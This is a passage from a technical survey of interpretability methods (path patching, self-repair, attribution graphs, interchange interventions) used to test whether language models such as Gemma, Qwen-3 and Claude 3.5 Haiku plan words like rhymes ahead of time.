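The base prompt is the original sentence, and the source prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names. The algorithm takes four runs.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the base prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the base prompt again with the sender's activation from the source run. Freeze every other attention head at its base activation, let the MLPs recompute, and record what reaches the receivers.
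4. Run the base prompt once more, give the receivers the recorded values, let everything after them recompute, and measure the output.

The third run isolates the path by freezing the outputs of the heads in between, so the sender's signal cannot pass through them. The MLPs are not frozen, so Wang and colleagues count a path as direct even if it passes through MLPs. McGrath and colleagues use a narrower definition that holds the MLPs fixed too.

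Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the path from each head to the final vector and found three heads that copy the right name. They then patched the paths into those heads' queries and found four earlier heads that steer the first three heads' attention away from "John". Finally, they patched the paths into the values of these four and found heads that detect the repeated name. Working backwards kept the search manageable, because GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 9,504 pairs in different layers, and each pair has three possible inputs to test. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes edge attribution patching, which takes less computation because it uses gradients to estimate the importance of connections without a separate run for each one.

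Path patching can find a path without revealing what information travels along it. Wang and colleagues expected the four steering heads to carry the name to avoid, but found that the heads also carry that name's position, which matters more. Reversing the position information changed the average logit difference from 3.55 in favour of the right name to 0.99 in favour of the wrong one. Reversing the name information only reduced it to 1.77, still in favour of the right name. A head that appears to deliver a plan could likewise be delivering a pointer to the position that later heads should attend to.

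### Testing a whole set of paths

Wang and colleagues changed the path they thought important and looked for a large effect. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned this round. They state which paths matter, feed the source input into all the others, and expect the output to stay the same. To do so, they give each path its own copy of the input. A small network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream computes

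y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path, so they rewrite the network as

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

An experimenter who believes that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output can give x₃ the source input and the other three copies the base input. If the belief is right, y should not change. The score for a set of paths is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the other paths patched) / (average change with all paths patched).

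Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, such a head promotes "athan". In the standard explanation, an early head marks each token with the one before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time and copy it. Tests on two induction heads in a two-layer model suggested that this explanation was incomplete, though not wrong. Its paths accounted for only 28.2 per cent of the heads' effect. Adding further paths raised the figure to 73.5 per cent, partly because one of the heads also promoted earlier tokens whether or not they continued a sequence.

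A set of paths can also score highly while omitting others that contribute to the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour decided by the majority vote of several identical components. Any set that contains a majority explains the output perfectly, even though the other components also vote. The score measures only whether the chosen paths are sufficient. Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing, which also tests claims about what the components represent.

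### Five heads that bring the rhyme to the line break

To find the heads behind the handoff around layer 30 in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui first replaced the output of one head at a time in layers 27 to 45, at the line break. No single replacement had a measurable effect.

They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word. Three heads attend almost exclusively to that word: head 4 in layer 30 (weight about 0.99) and heads 14 and 15 in layer 28 (0.97 and 0.95). Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads with their outputs from the source run still had almost no effect. With five heads, 46 per cent of the lines rhymed with the source word, compared with 63 per cent when Ma and Rui replaced the whole residual vector at the best single layer.

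A head's output in the source run may reflect any difference between the two runs, so Ma and Rui added a stricter test in two stages. First, they ran the base prompt ("fright"), replaced only the vector at the last word with the one from the source run ("fear"), and stored what each candidate head then wrote to the line break. Second, they ran the unaltered base prompt and inserted the stored outputs of the chosen heads, so "fear" could influence the second line only through those heads. Patching the top five heads gave a rate of 57 per cent, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole vector. Patching randomly chosen heads or a control set based on the comma had no effect, however many heads they patched. Replacing MLP outputs at the line break also had no effect, which suggests that attention moves the information.

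The controls make it very likely that these five heads can carry the rhyme information. The 90 per cent figure is much less certain, because it compares the best result across different numbers of heads with the best result across layers, both on the same five prompt pairs, and the confidence interval for the ratio extends past 100 per cent. The five heads recover 85 per cent of the 67 per cent that Ma and Rui reached by patching all layers at the line break. The stricter test oddly gave the higher rate, but with so few pairs, the gap between 46 and 57 per cent could be noise.

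The jump between three heads and five may be a threshold effect. While most of the heads still bring "fright" to the line break, "fear" may be too weak to change the rhyme. Ma and Rui's measure would then hide each head's contribution, because it counts only lines that switch to the new rhyme. A measure based on the logits of rhyming words at the end of the line might have detected effects from single heads.

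The stricter patch became less effective as more heads were added, with the rate falling to 47 per cent with ten heads and 32 per cent with fifteen. Ma and Rui take the peak at five as a sign that the mechanism is sparse. But if the additional heads were irrelevant, patching them should have changed nothing. They may carry other information that conflicts with the new rhyme, or the larger patch may push the model into an unusual state. The sweep also compared only the top five heads, the top ten and so on, so some other combination might work better.

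Ranking heads by attention can miss some that matter. The attention weight shows how much a head draws on a position but not what it copies from there, so a head with moderate attention could move more of the rhyme than one with a weight of 0.99. A head that reads the rhyme from an intermediate position would also rank low, although the failure of patches at the comma makes that route less likely. The ranking would also miss heads that direct the attention of the other five, like the steering heads in GPT-2 small. Ma and Rui's prompt pairs could not reveal the signal from such heads if it only pointed to the last word, because that word is in the same place in both prompts.

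The first stage is also less strict than Wang and colleagues' algorithm, since Ma and Rui do not describe freezing the other heads. The activations they stored for a head in layer 30 could therefore include information that first passed through a head in layer 28. This would not change the conclusion about the five heads as a group, but it makes their individual roles uncertain.

These experiments all trace how the rhyme gets to the line break, but none identifies the heads that read it there while the model writes the second line. They also don't resolve Ma and Rui's caveat that the model may respond to the line break only when a foreign rhyme is inserted there. A further path patch could use the line break as the sender and the heads active at later words as receivers. Testing normal use would also require blocking that route in a run with no inserted rhyme and checking whether the original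 rhyme disappears.

### One connection between two moves

Jenner and colleagues had already patched squares in the chess network Leela and identified the target squares of the third and first moves as the two ends of a likely route. When they patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn, one head in layer 12, L12H12, had by far the largest average effect.

Leela's heads can attend from any square to any other, so each has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the puzzle with the knight on g6 and the rook on h4, this weight connects h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues set only that weight to zero. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability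 from 50 to 18 per cent.

Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same head together had a much smaller effect. This rules out the simplest objection, that any damage to an important head would hurt the network's play. It also largely answers the usual worry about replacing activations with zeros, since the larger disturbance did less harm. At least part of the later move's influence on the present one therefore runs through this connection. But the effect exceeded 1.5 in little more than a tenth of the puzzles, so the connection was not decisive in most of them, even though they had been chosen to favour look-ahead.

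Jenner and colleagues also found heads that seem to compute the consequences of the later move. They counted 22 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook there would attack. To test this, they took puzzles with more than three moves and blocked the information leaving the third move's target square in the heads for the piece that moves there. They left open the connection to the square the piece came from, so that the network could still represent the move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

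This is better evidence of where a network reads a future move than anything available for the couplets. The specific piece matters, which would be hard to explain if h4 were important only as a square on the current board. The explanation is incomplete because the same heads probably also handle the pieces already on the board. Jenner and colleagues also expect heads other than L12H12 to carry information back to the first move.

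### Backup heads and self-repair

After finding the three heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues disabled all three by replacing their outputs with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the path patching with those heads disabled and found that heads that normally work against the right name did so less, while other heads had begun to promote it. They named eight of the latter Backup Name Mover Heads. An investigator who had only disabled the original heads would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

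McGrath and colleagues use a small model to describe the difficulty. Its output is y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and the component x normally equals u. If an experimenter sets x to 0 and y stays the same, there are two simple explanations.

| Explanation | Rest of the network | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | f = −x, which always cancels the component | 0 and 0 |
| Self-repair | f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise | u and u |

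The total effect of x is zero under both erasure and self-repair. The component never contributes to the output under erasure, but under self-repair it normally produces the whole output, and something else takes over only when it fails.

McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in a seven-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced the output of an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits, the figure that Heimersheim and Nanda cite for backups. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

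Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also occurs with single heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head, so no fixed correction can recover a head's normal contribution from the result of a knockout.

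Some self-repair comes from the normalization before the unembedding, which divides the residual vector by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the other components' outputs usually shortens the vector, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division than they were before the removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for up to about 30 per cent of self-repair on average, though they regard the figure as rough. They suggest freezing the scaling factor, not replacing activations with zeros, or patching paths instead of whole components.

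Later layers also partly reverse the contributions of earlier ones when nobody has intervened. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this between adjacent layers in five of seven model families. The reversals are especially common at line breaks. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line-break token averaged 12.4 reversals, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". They did not test Gemma-3-27B token by token, but if it behaves similarly, later layers may remove part of what the five heads write to the line break before any later word can read it.

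The result of knocking out those five heads would therefore be hard to interpret. If Gemma-3-27B still rhymed with "fright", the heads might be unnecessary, or later heads might have read the information from the last word of the first line, where it is still available. Repeating the path patching with the heads knocked out, as Wang and colleagues did, could distinguish these explanations. Ma and Rui tested whether the heads can introduce a new rhyme, but not what happens to the original rhyme without them.

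## Attribution graphs: searching for plan features without naming them first

Activation patching and path patching both start from a guess. To patch "fear" into a "fright" prompt, an investigator must already suspect that the rhyme matters and write a second prompt with a different rhyme. An attribution graph needs only one prompt and one output token. It traces the token's score back through thousands of learned features, and the investigator works out afterwards what those features represent. If a model prepares the word "night" at the line break, a feature for "night" can appear there even if nobody was looking for one.

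*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Both papers and the model come from the AI company Anthropic.

### From one prompt to a graph

The first step is to train a transcoder, which takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output by way of a much larger set of features. Almost all of these features are zero at any one time. In the simplest version, each layer has its own transcoder. If h is the MLP's input and h′ its output, the transcoder computes

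z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h̃′ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first line gives the activation of every feature, with f setting negative or small values to zero. The second turns the active features into a prediction, h̃′, of the MLP's output. Training reduces the squared difference between h̃′ and h′ and penalises activity, so few features are active together. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs the vector it receives, so it describes what that vector contains. A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation, which lets researchers follow an effect from one feature to the next.

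Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ.

Here x(ℓ) is the residual vector at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the feature activations, ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The sparsity penalty for a feature with activation a and decoder vectors of total length ‖d‖ is proportional to tanh(c‖d‖a), where c is a constant. The penalty levels off as a grows, so it mostly limits how many features are active rather than how strongly they activate.

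The cross-layer design shortens graphs because models often repeat the same feature across successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, though. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with two billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with nine billion.

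Swapping every MLP for its transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model had ten million features and predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Errors build up from layer to layer, so the replacement model is too inaccurate for tracing a particular output.

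Researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the true MLP output, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

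Freezing these quantities makes the interactions between features linear, so each has an exact size. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t, summed over layers from that of s up to the one before t.

In this formula, a_s is the activation of the source, d_s(ℓ) is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector with which the target reads the residual stream. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how a signal travels from the source's position to the target's through residual connections and frozen attention heads. If a "night" feature has an activation of 4, and the vector it writes has a dot product of 0.5 with the target's encoder vector after J(ℓ) is applied, the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, so if the other edges contribute 3, the "night" feature supplies two fifths of the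 total.

These edges are direct effects, but "direct" has a different meaning here than in path patching. Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads and counted a path through an MLP as direct. In an attribution graph, a path through attention heads counts as direct, but a path through another transcoder feature does not.

Besides features, the graph has nodes for the input tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges so that the inputs to every node sum to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, then

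B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other node along paths of all lengths. They keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

The remaining features have no names, so a researcher labels them by looking at the texts on which each is most active and the tokens it directly promotes. The researcher then groups features with similar roles into a supernode and treats it as a single unit.

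The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene in the original. A researcher suppresses a group of features or injects an inactive one, then checks whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some agreement is automatic because Ameisen and colleagues fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and freeze the attention patterns, so the direct effect of one feature on the next nearly has to match the edge between them. Effects one or more steps further on are more informative. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, which don't depend on these details of the intervention.

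### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced "rabbit" back, an important part of the graph lay at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" activated features there for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These activated features just before the end of the second line that promote "rabbit". The researchers had expected improvisation, with features for the rhyme and for the topic combining at the end of the second line to produce "rabbit".

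In the first set of interventions, Lindsey and colleagues kept the words of the second line fixed and measured the probability of the last word. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, trying one position at a time. The intervention worked only at the line break. Since the words in between stayed the same, the edit can't have worked by changing only the next word and letting the rest of the line follow from it.

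A second graph, starting from the word "like", contained the same "rabbit" features. Here they promoted features for comparisons, which in turn promoted "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the transition to one that suits "habit". When the model could rewrite the whole line, it wrote a different sentence that led to the new ending.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can hold a plan, and not only a rhyme, at a line break. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so suppressing one and getting the other changes the word but keeps the sound. None of Ma and Rui's prompt pairs did this. The effect on "like" also meets the condition of backward planning across several words.

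To test whether the result held more widely, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. If each poem supplied one line per word, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 56 to 81 per cent, or somewhat wider if lines from the same poem resemble each other.

The new lines usually led up to their endings well, but they didn't have to rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The edit changed the plan, and the model did not restore the rhyme. Bush and colleagues would not have counted such an edit as a success in Sokoban, where the agent still had to solve the level. Perhaps Haiku does not check a planned word against the rhyme once it is in place, or perhaps the injection was strong enough to override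 the check. Among the successful "rabbit" injections, Lindsey and colleagues list a line that ends in "a timid hare". Either their count allowed near-synonyms, or the line was listed by mistake. Either way, the feature seems to represent the idea of the animal as well as the word.

The "green" feature is active on the word "green" and its misspellings in many kinds of text. It acts as a plan in the couplet because of where it is active and which later features respond to it, not because it is specialized for planning. Deleting the feature everywhere would remove much more than one planned ending, so an edit to the plan has to be limited to the line break.

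Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have no features for the other words, or Haiku may not always plan. Across all the tasks they tried, they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of prompts. They present the couplet as proof that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. In the one other case of working backwards they report, Haiku started from a target answer and invented an intermediate value in its written reasoning that would lead to it.

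### "Accountant" before "an"

Other researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, but they can run the method on open models. The circuit-tracer library, described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, computes the graphs for any model that already has transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen used it on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each.

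Hanna and Ameisen tested the models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Anthropic's language model Claude 4 Sonnet drafted the descriptions, and Hanna and Ameisen filtered them by hand and rewrote some where necessary. The intended noun takes "a" in 353 of them and "an" in 105. All five models wrote "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. Only the largest did equally well on "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a". When given the correct article, the mid-sized models usually named the intended noun, so ignorance of the nouns doesn't explain their difficulty with "an".

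In a typical graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features are active at the word "is". They feed features that promote "accountant", which activate others that promote "an". To test this on many prompts, Hanna and Ameisen identified planning features with a rule instead of their own judgement. A feature counted if it was active at "is" and promoted the expected noun or its first fragment, or if that noun appeared in five of the ten texts on which the feature was most active.

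On prompts that a model had answered correctly, setting these features to zero lowered the probability of the right article for "an" prompts but barely changed it for "a" prompts. On prompts that a model had got wrong, multiplying the features by five sharply raised the probability of "an" where "an" was correct, even in the models with four and eight billion parameters.

As a baseline, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Zeroing random features occasionally hurt performance, but amplifying them never helped. The amplification is better evidence than the zeroing because general damage can lower the probability of a right answer, but is unlikely to raise it on exactly the prompts where the model had failed.

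Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features, as in their test for direct promotion. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and amplifying them lost most of its benefit. Both results suggest that the planning features act through other features, as the graph indicates.

The evidence applies mainly to the 105 "an" prompts. A model that writes "a" by default is right on the other 353 without planning, and zeroing the planning features on those prompts changed almost nothing. The mid-sized models also had far fewer active planning features on the "an" prompts they failed than on those they got right. These models may not yet represent the noun strongly enough at "is", since amplifying the traces of it that are present improves their choice of article.

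The same experiments worked on sentences such as "there is 1 dog left". They failed on the Spanish articles "el" and "la", because few planning features were active and the active ones tended to represent the English noun, which has no gender. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan one task at a time. An investigator who finds a plan in one task can't assume that the model plans the same way in another.

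### A different result in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues repeated the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B and automated the search. For each token in the second line, they looked for a small set of sparse-autoencoder features that recovered at least 60 per cent of the model's original prediction when all other features were set to zero. This left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position. They kept those that pointed towards a later token, grouped them by that token, and subtracted each group at earlier positions to see whether the text changed as their definition of planning requires.

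No group passed for any word before the rhyme, so Gemma-2-2B seems to improvise, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to do. Of the roughly 26,000 features that contributed to "habit", some responded to fragments of sound such as "et", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab".

Haiku's result therefore doesn't hold for every model that can complete the couplet. Size is a plausible reason, since Ma and Rui's patches at the line break also failed in the smaller Gemma-3 models. But the negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one would be, because the search covers only features the autoencoder has learned, and a plan could be in the part of the prediction that the selected features don't recover.

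Nainani and colleagues did find planning when the same model wrote code. They used 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version could solve. One asks for a list of pairs sorted by the second element, which Python writes as x[1]. While the model was predicting the comma after the list's name, a feature for "1" was already active. When they subtracted that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and left out the sorting rule. In another problem, the model began a line with "digits" because it was about to sort them. Without the "sort" feature, it began a different program, which failed the tests.

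A third example exposes a weakness in the criteria. The model is asked to compute the n-th tetrahedral number and uses the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace the planned "2" back to a feature in the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. If the instructions have the usual order, "find the n-th tetrahedral number", that feature would be active for any problem that opened with the same words, because information moves only forwards through the text. Subtracting the feature made the model switch to a different method, so it passes the test. But it can't be a plan for this formula, although features at later positions might be.

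Across the coding problems, the model switched between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next. The base model, which had not been instruction-tuned, solved the problems that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning refines planning already present in the base model.

### Frozen attention

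The graphs show what information attention heads move between positions but not why the heads attend where they do, which in some tasks is the main question. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph correctly attributes "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found it. The model found the name because it followed "Aunt" earlier in the text, and this affected only the attention pattern. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter's earlier appearance and omitted how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

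Attribution graphs freeze attention, so in couplets they can miss the step that determines whether the model plans at all. Hanna and Ameisen's graphs for Qwen-3 contained rhyme features at the end of the first line and again late in the second, along with features that mark the approaching end of a line. Hanna and Ameisen suspected that these end-of-line features make the model attend back to the first line to retrieve the rhyme. The graphs couldn't confirm this, so they tested it separately by strongly suppressing the end-of-line features in the first line of couplets that had all rhymed before. The share of second lines that rhymed fell below 20 per cent in all but the smallest model, although the text stayed fluent.

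This account fits Ma and Rui's patching results in Qwen3-32B, where a patch at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme and a patch at the line break did not. We would expect this if Qwen-3 retrieves the rhyme from the first line when the second is nearly finished.

In principle, attribution can cover attention too. The score that a head gives to an earlier position, before normalisation, is the product x_qᵀ W x_k. Here, x_q is the residual vector at the current position, x_k the one at the earlier position, and W a matrix belonging to the head. If x_q is a sum of feature vectors a_i u_i, and x_k a sum of b_j v_j, the score becomes

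Σ a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j), summed over all pairs i, j.

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, such as "near the end of a line" at the current position and "end of a line" at the earlier one. The number of pairs makes the terms difficult to analyze. In Haiku, an average of 235 features are active per token, which could mean about 55,000 pairs for one head and two positions. Several heads may also perform a function jointly, so that none is interpretable alone. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training sparse replacements for attention layers as well, and call the problem one of the most important for future research.

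### Error terms and the choice of units

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Whatever it fails to reconstruct goes into error terms, which influence later nodes but have no inputs or labels of their own. These are usually a minor problem, but sometimes they hide the whole mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

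A plan could be hidden in the same way, which is one of the two explanations for the poems without planned-word features. Error terms also matter when a feature is present, because suppressing the feature leaves any part of the plan in the error term untouched. This may be one reason why Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, rather than to zero, before the output changed much. Such values are outside the model's normal range, but general disruption would not explain a coherent line that ends in "habit". Still, the strength needed suggests that the labelled features are only part of the mechanism.

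Using the MLPs' own neurons would avoid training a transcoder, and a full set of neurons leaves no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders substantially more interpretable than neurons for a given level of accuracy, although they expected graphs of raw neurons to be useful too. Hanna and Ameisen cite later work by Arora and colleagues (2025), which suggests that neurons alone may be enough to trace circuits. This would make it easier to compare model families, few of which have transcoders. Maar and colleagues do without a graph and use simpler steering methods that they can apply to many models. These methods can test for a rhyme or an answer chosen in advance, but they cannot discover one the researchers had not thought of.

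### From the replacement model to the original

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could produce the right activations through the wrong steps. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this mutual reinforcement. If the original model does work this way, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but less accurate.

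Ameisen and colleagues measured the mismatch in two ways. First, they removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. Second, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancy grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a short step, such as from "rabbit" to comparison features, than for the size of an effect at the end of a long chain.

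The published interventions are a fairly lenient test of the graphs. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These tests support the claim that "rabbit" features influence the ending, but they don't confirm each edge in the graph.

### One prompt at a time, labelled by hand

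A graph explains one output on one prompt, and the same concept may involve other features elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders split the concept more finely. Suppressing the "rabbit" features found in the carrot couplet might therefore miss others that prepare the same word in another poem. Injection seems to transfer better, since "green" came from one poem and worked in others.

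Researchers can calculate connections between features that hold for every prompt, but many of the largest link features that are never active together and so have no effect. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, so a plan that the model suppresses won't appear. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing prompts on which the feature is active with similar ones on which it isn't. That works, but researchers must again guess a useful contrast in advance.

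Labelling features is the most subjective part of the method. Addition is a rare case where researchers can check the labels, because they can run every pair of two-digit numbers and record exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied on examples of text. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 32 + 43. Researchers can't test every possible poem, so a label like "rabbit" could be wrong in ways that are harder to notice.

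Lindsey and colleagues made wishful labelling less likely by fixing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. Hanna and Ameisen's rule reduces that risk further, because anyone can apply it to new prompts and get the same features. But the experimenters must choose a noun before they use the rule to find features, so at that stage the search depends on a hypothesis.

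## Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search: testing a stated plan variable

With an attribution graph, a researcher sees which features are active and then decides that one of them is a plan. An interchange intervention requires the researcher to state a hypothesis first. The hypothesis is a small program that computes what the network would compute if it had a plan, together with a claim about which site holds that plan. The program predicts the result of every swap at the site, so the experiment can prove the hypothesis wrong.

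### A program to compare the network with

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, ask when a neural network implements a simple algorithm. Their answer uses causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one. The simple, or high-level, model is a list of variables, each with a rule for calculating it from the others. For the couplet, the rules could be

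plan = choose(first line)

middle words = lead_up(first line, plan)

last word = plan.

An alignment pairs each variable with a site, for instance "plan" with the residual vector at the line break after layer 33. It also includes a translation, τ, from network states to values of the variables, so that one vector counts as "night" and another as "light". The model is an abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every value i at the site,

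τ(N(x | do(site = i))) = H(τ(x) | do(plan = τ(i))),

where N is the network and H the high-level model. The left side alters the network and translates the result. The right side translates first and alters the model. If the two always agree, anyone can predict the effect of an edit to the network by running the three-line program.

Nobody can test every value, so researchers use values from real runs. They copy the site's activation from a source run into a base run, as in activation patching, and make the same swap in the high-level model. If the plan is "light" in the source and "night" in the base, the model predicts a line that ends in "light". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the prediction comes true:

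IIA = (swaps after which network and model give the same output) / (all swaps).

A score of 100 per cent means that the causal model correctly predicts the result of every swap in the test. Other causal models may predict the same results, and a poor choice of swaps can give a wrong model a score close to 100 per cent.

### An agent with a goal, a route and a next action

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle of a 3×3 board. Its goal is the top left or top right corner, and a sign shows whether it should go up or sideways first. This gives four possible two-move routes. The agent's memory carries over from one move to the next, and an experimenter suspects that a site in this memory holds the route. Before the first move, the experimenter replaces the activation at that site with one from a source run, then records both moves.

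Three high-level models reproduce the agent's normal behaviour perfectly. In the plan model, the site holds the whole route, so after a swap the agent follows the source's route. In the next-action model, the site holds only the first move. The agent then works out the second from the base board, going up if it isn't yet in the top row and otherwise sideways towards its goal. In the goal model, the site holds the corner, and the agent combines the source's corner with the base's sign. The table lists each model's predictions for eight swaps.

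| Pair | Base route | Source route | Plan model | Next-action model | Goal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, up | left, up | left, up | left, up | left, up |
| 2 | left, up | right, up | right, up | right, up | right, up |
| 3 | right, up | up, right | up, right | up, right | right, up |
| 4 | up, left | left, up | left, up | left, up | up, left |
| 5 | up, right | left, up | left, up | left, up | up, left |
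| 6 | left, up | up, left | up, left | up, left | left, up |
| 7 | up, right | up, left | up, left | up, right | up, left |
| 8 | left, up | up, right | up, right | up, left | right, up |

Suppose the site holds only the next action, so the agent does what the fifth column predicts. The next-action model then scores 8/8. The plan model is false but still scores 6/8, or 75 per cent, because the two models make the same prediction on six of the pairs. It fails on pairs 7 and 8, where their predictions differ. If the site held the plan instead, the two scores would be reversed.

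These two models make different predictions for only four of the 16 possible combinations of base and source route, those in which the goals differ and the source route starts with "up". A false plan model would therefore average 75 per cent on pairs drawn at random. If the experimenter recorded only the first move, no pair could separate the models. Pair 8 is the most useful in the table because all three models make different predictions for it. It makes sense to work out the predictions of rival models before running the experiment and to report accuracy on the pairs where they differ.

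Ma and Rui's couplets have the same problem as pairs 1 to 6, because after every swap a plan model predicts the same rhyme as a model that holds only the word to rhyme with.

### Learning which directions hold the variable

The plan variable need not fill a whole site, and it need not correspond to particular neurons either. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

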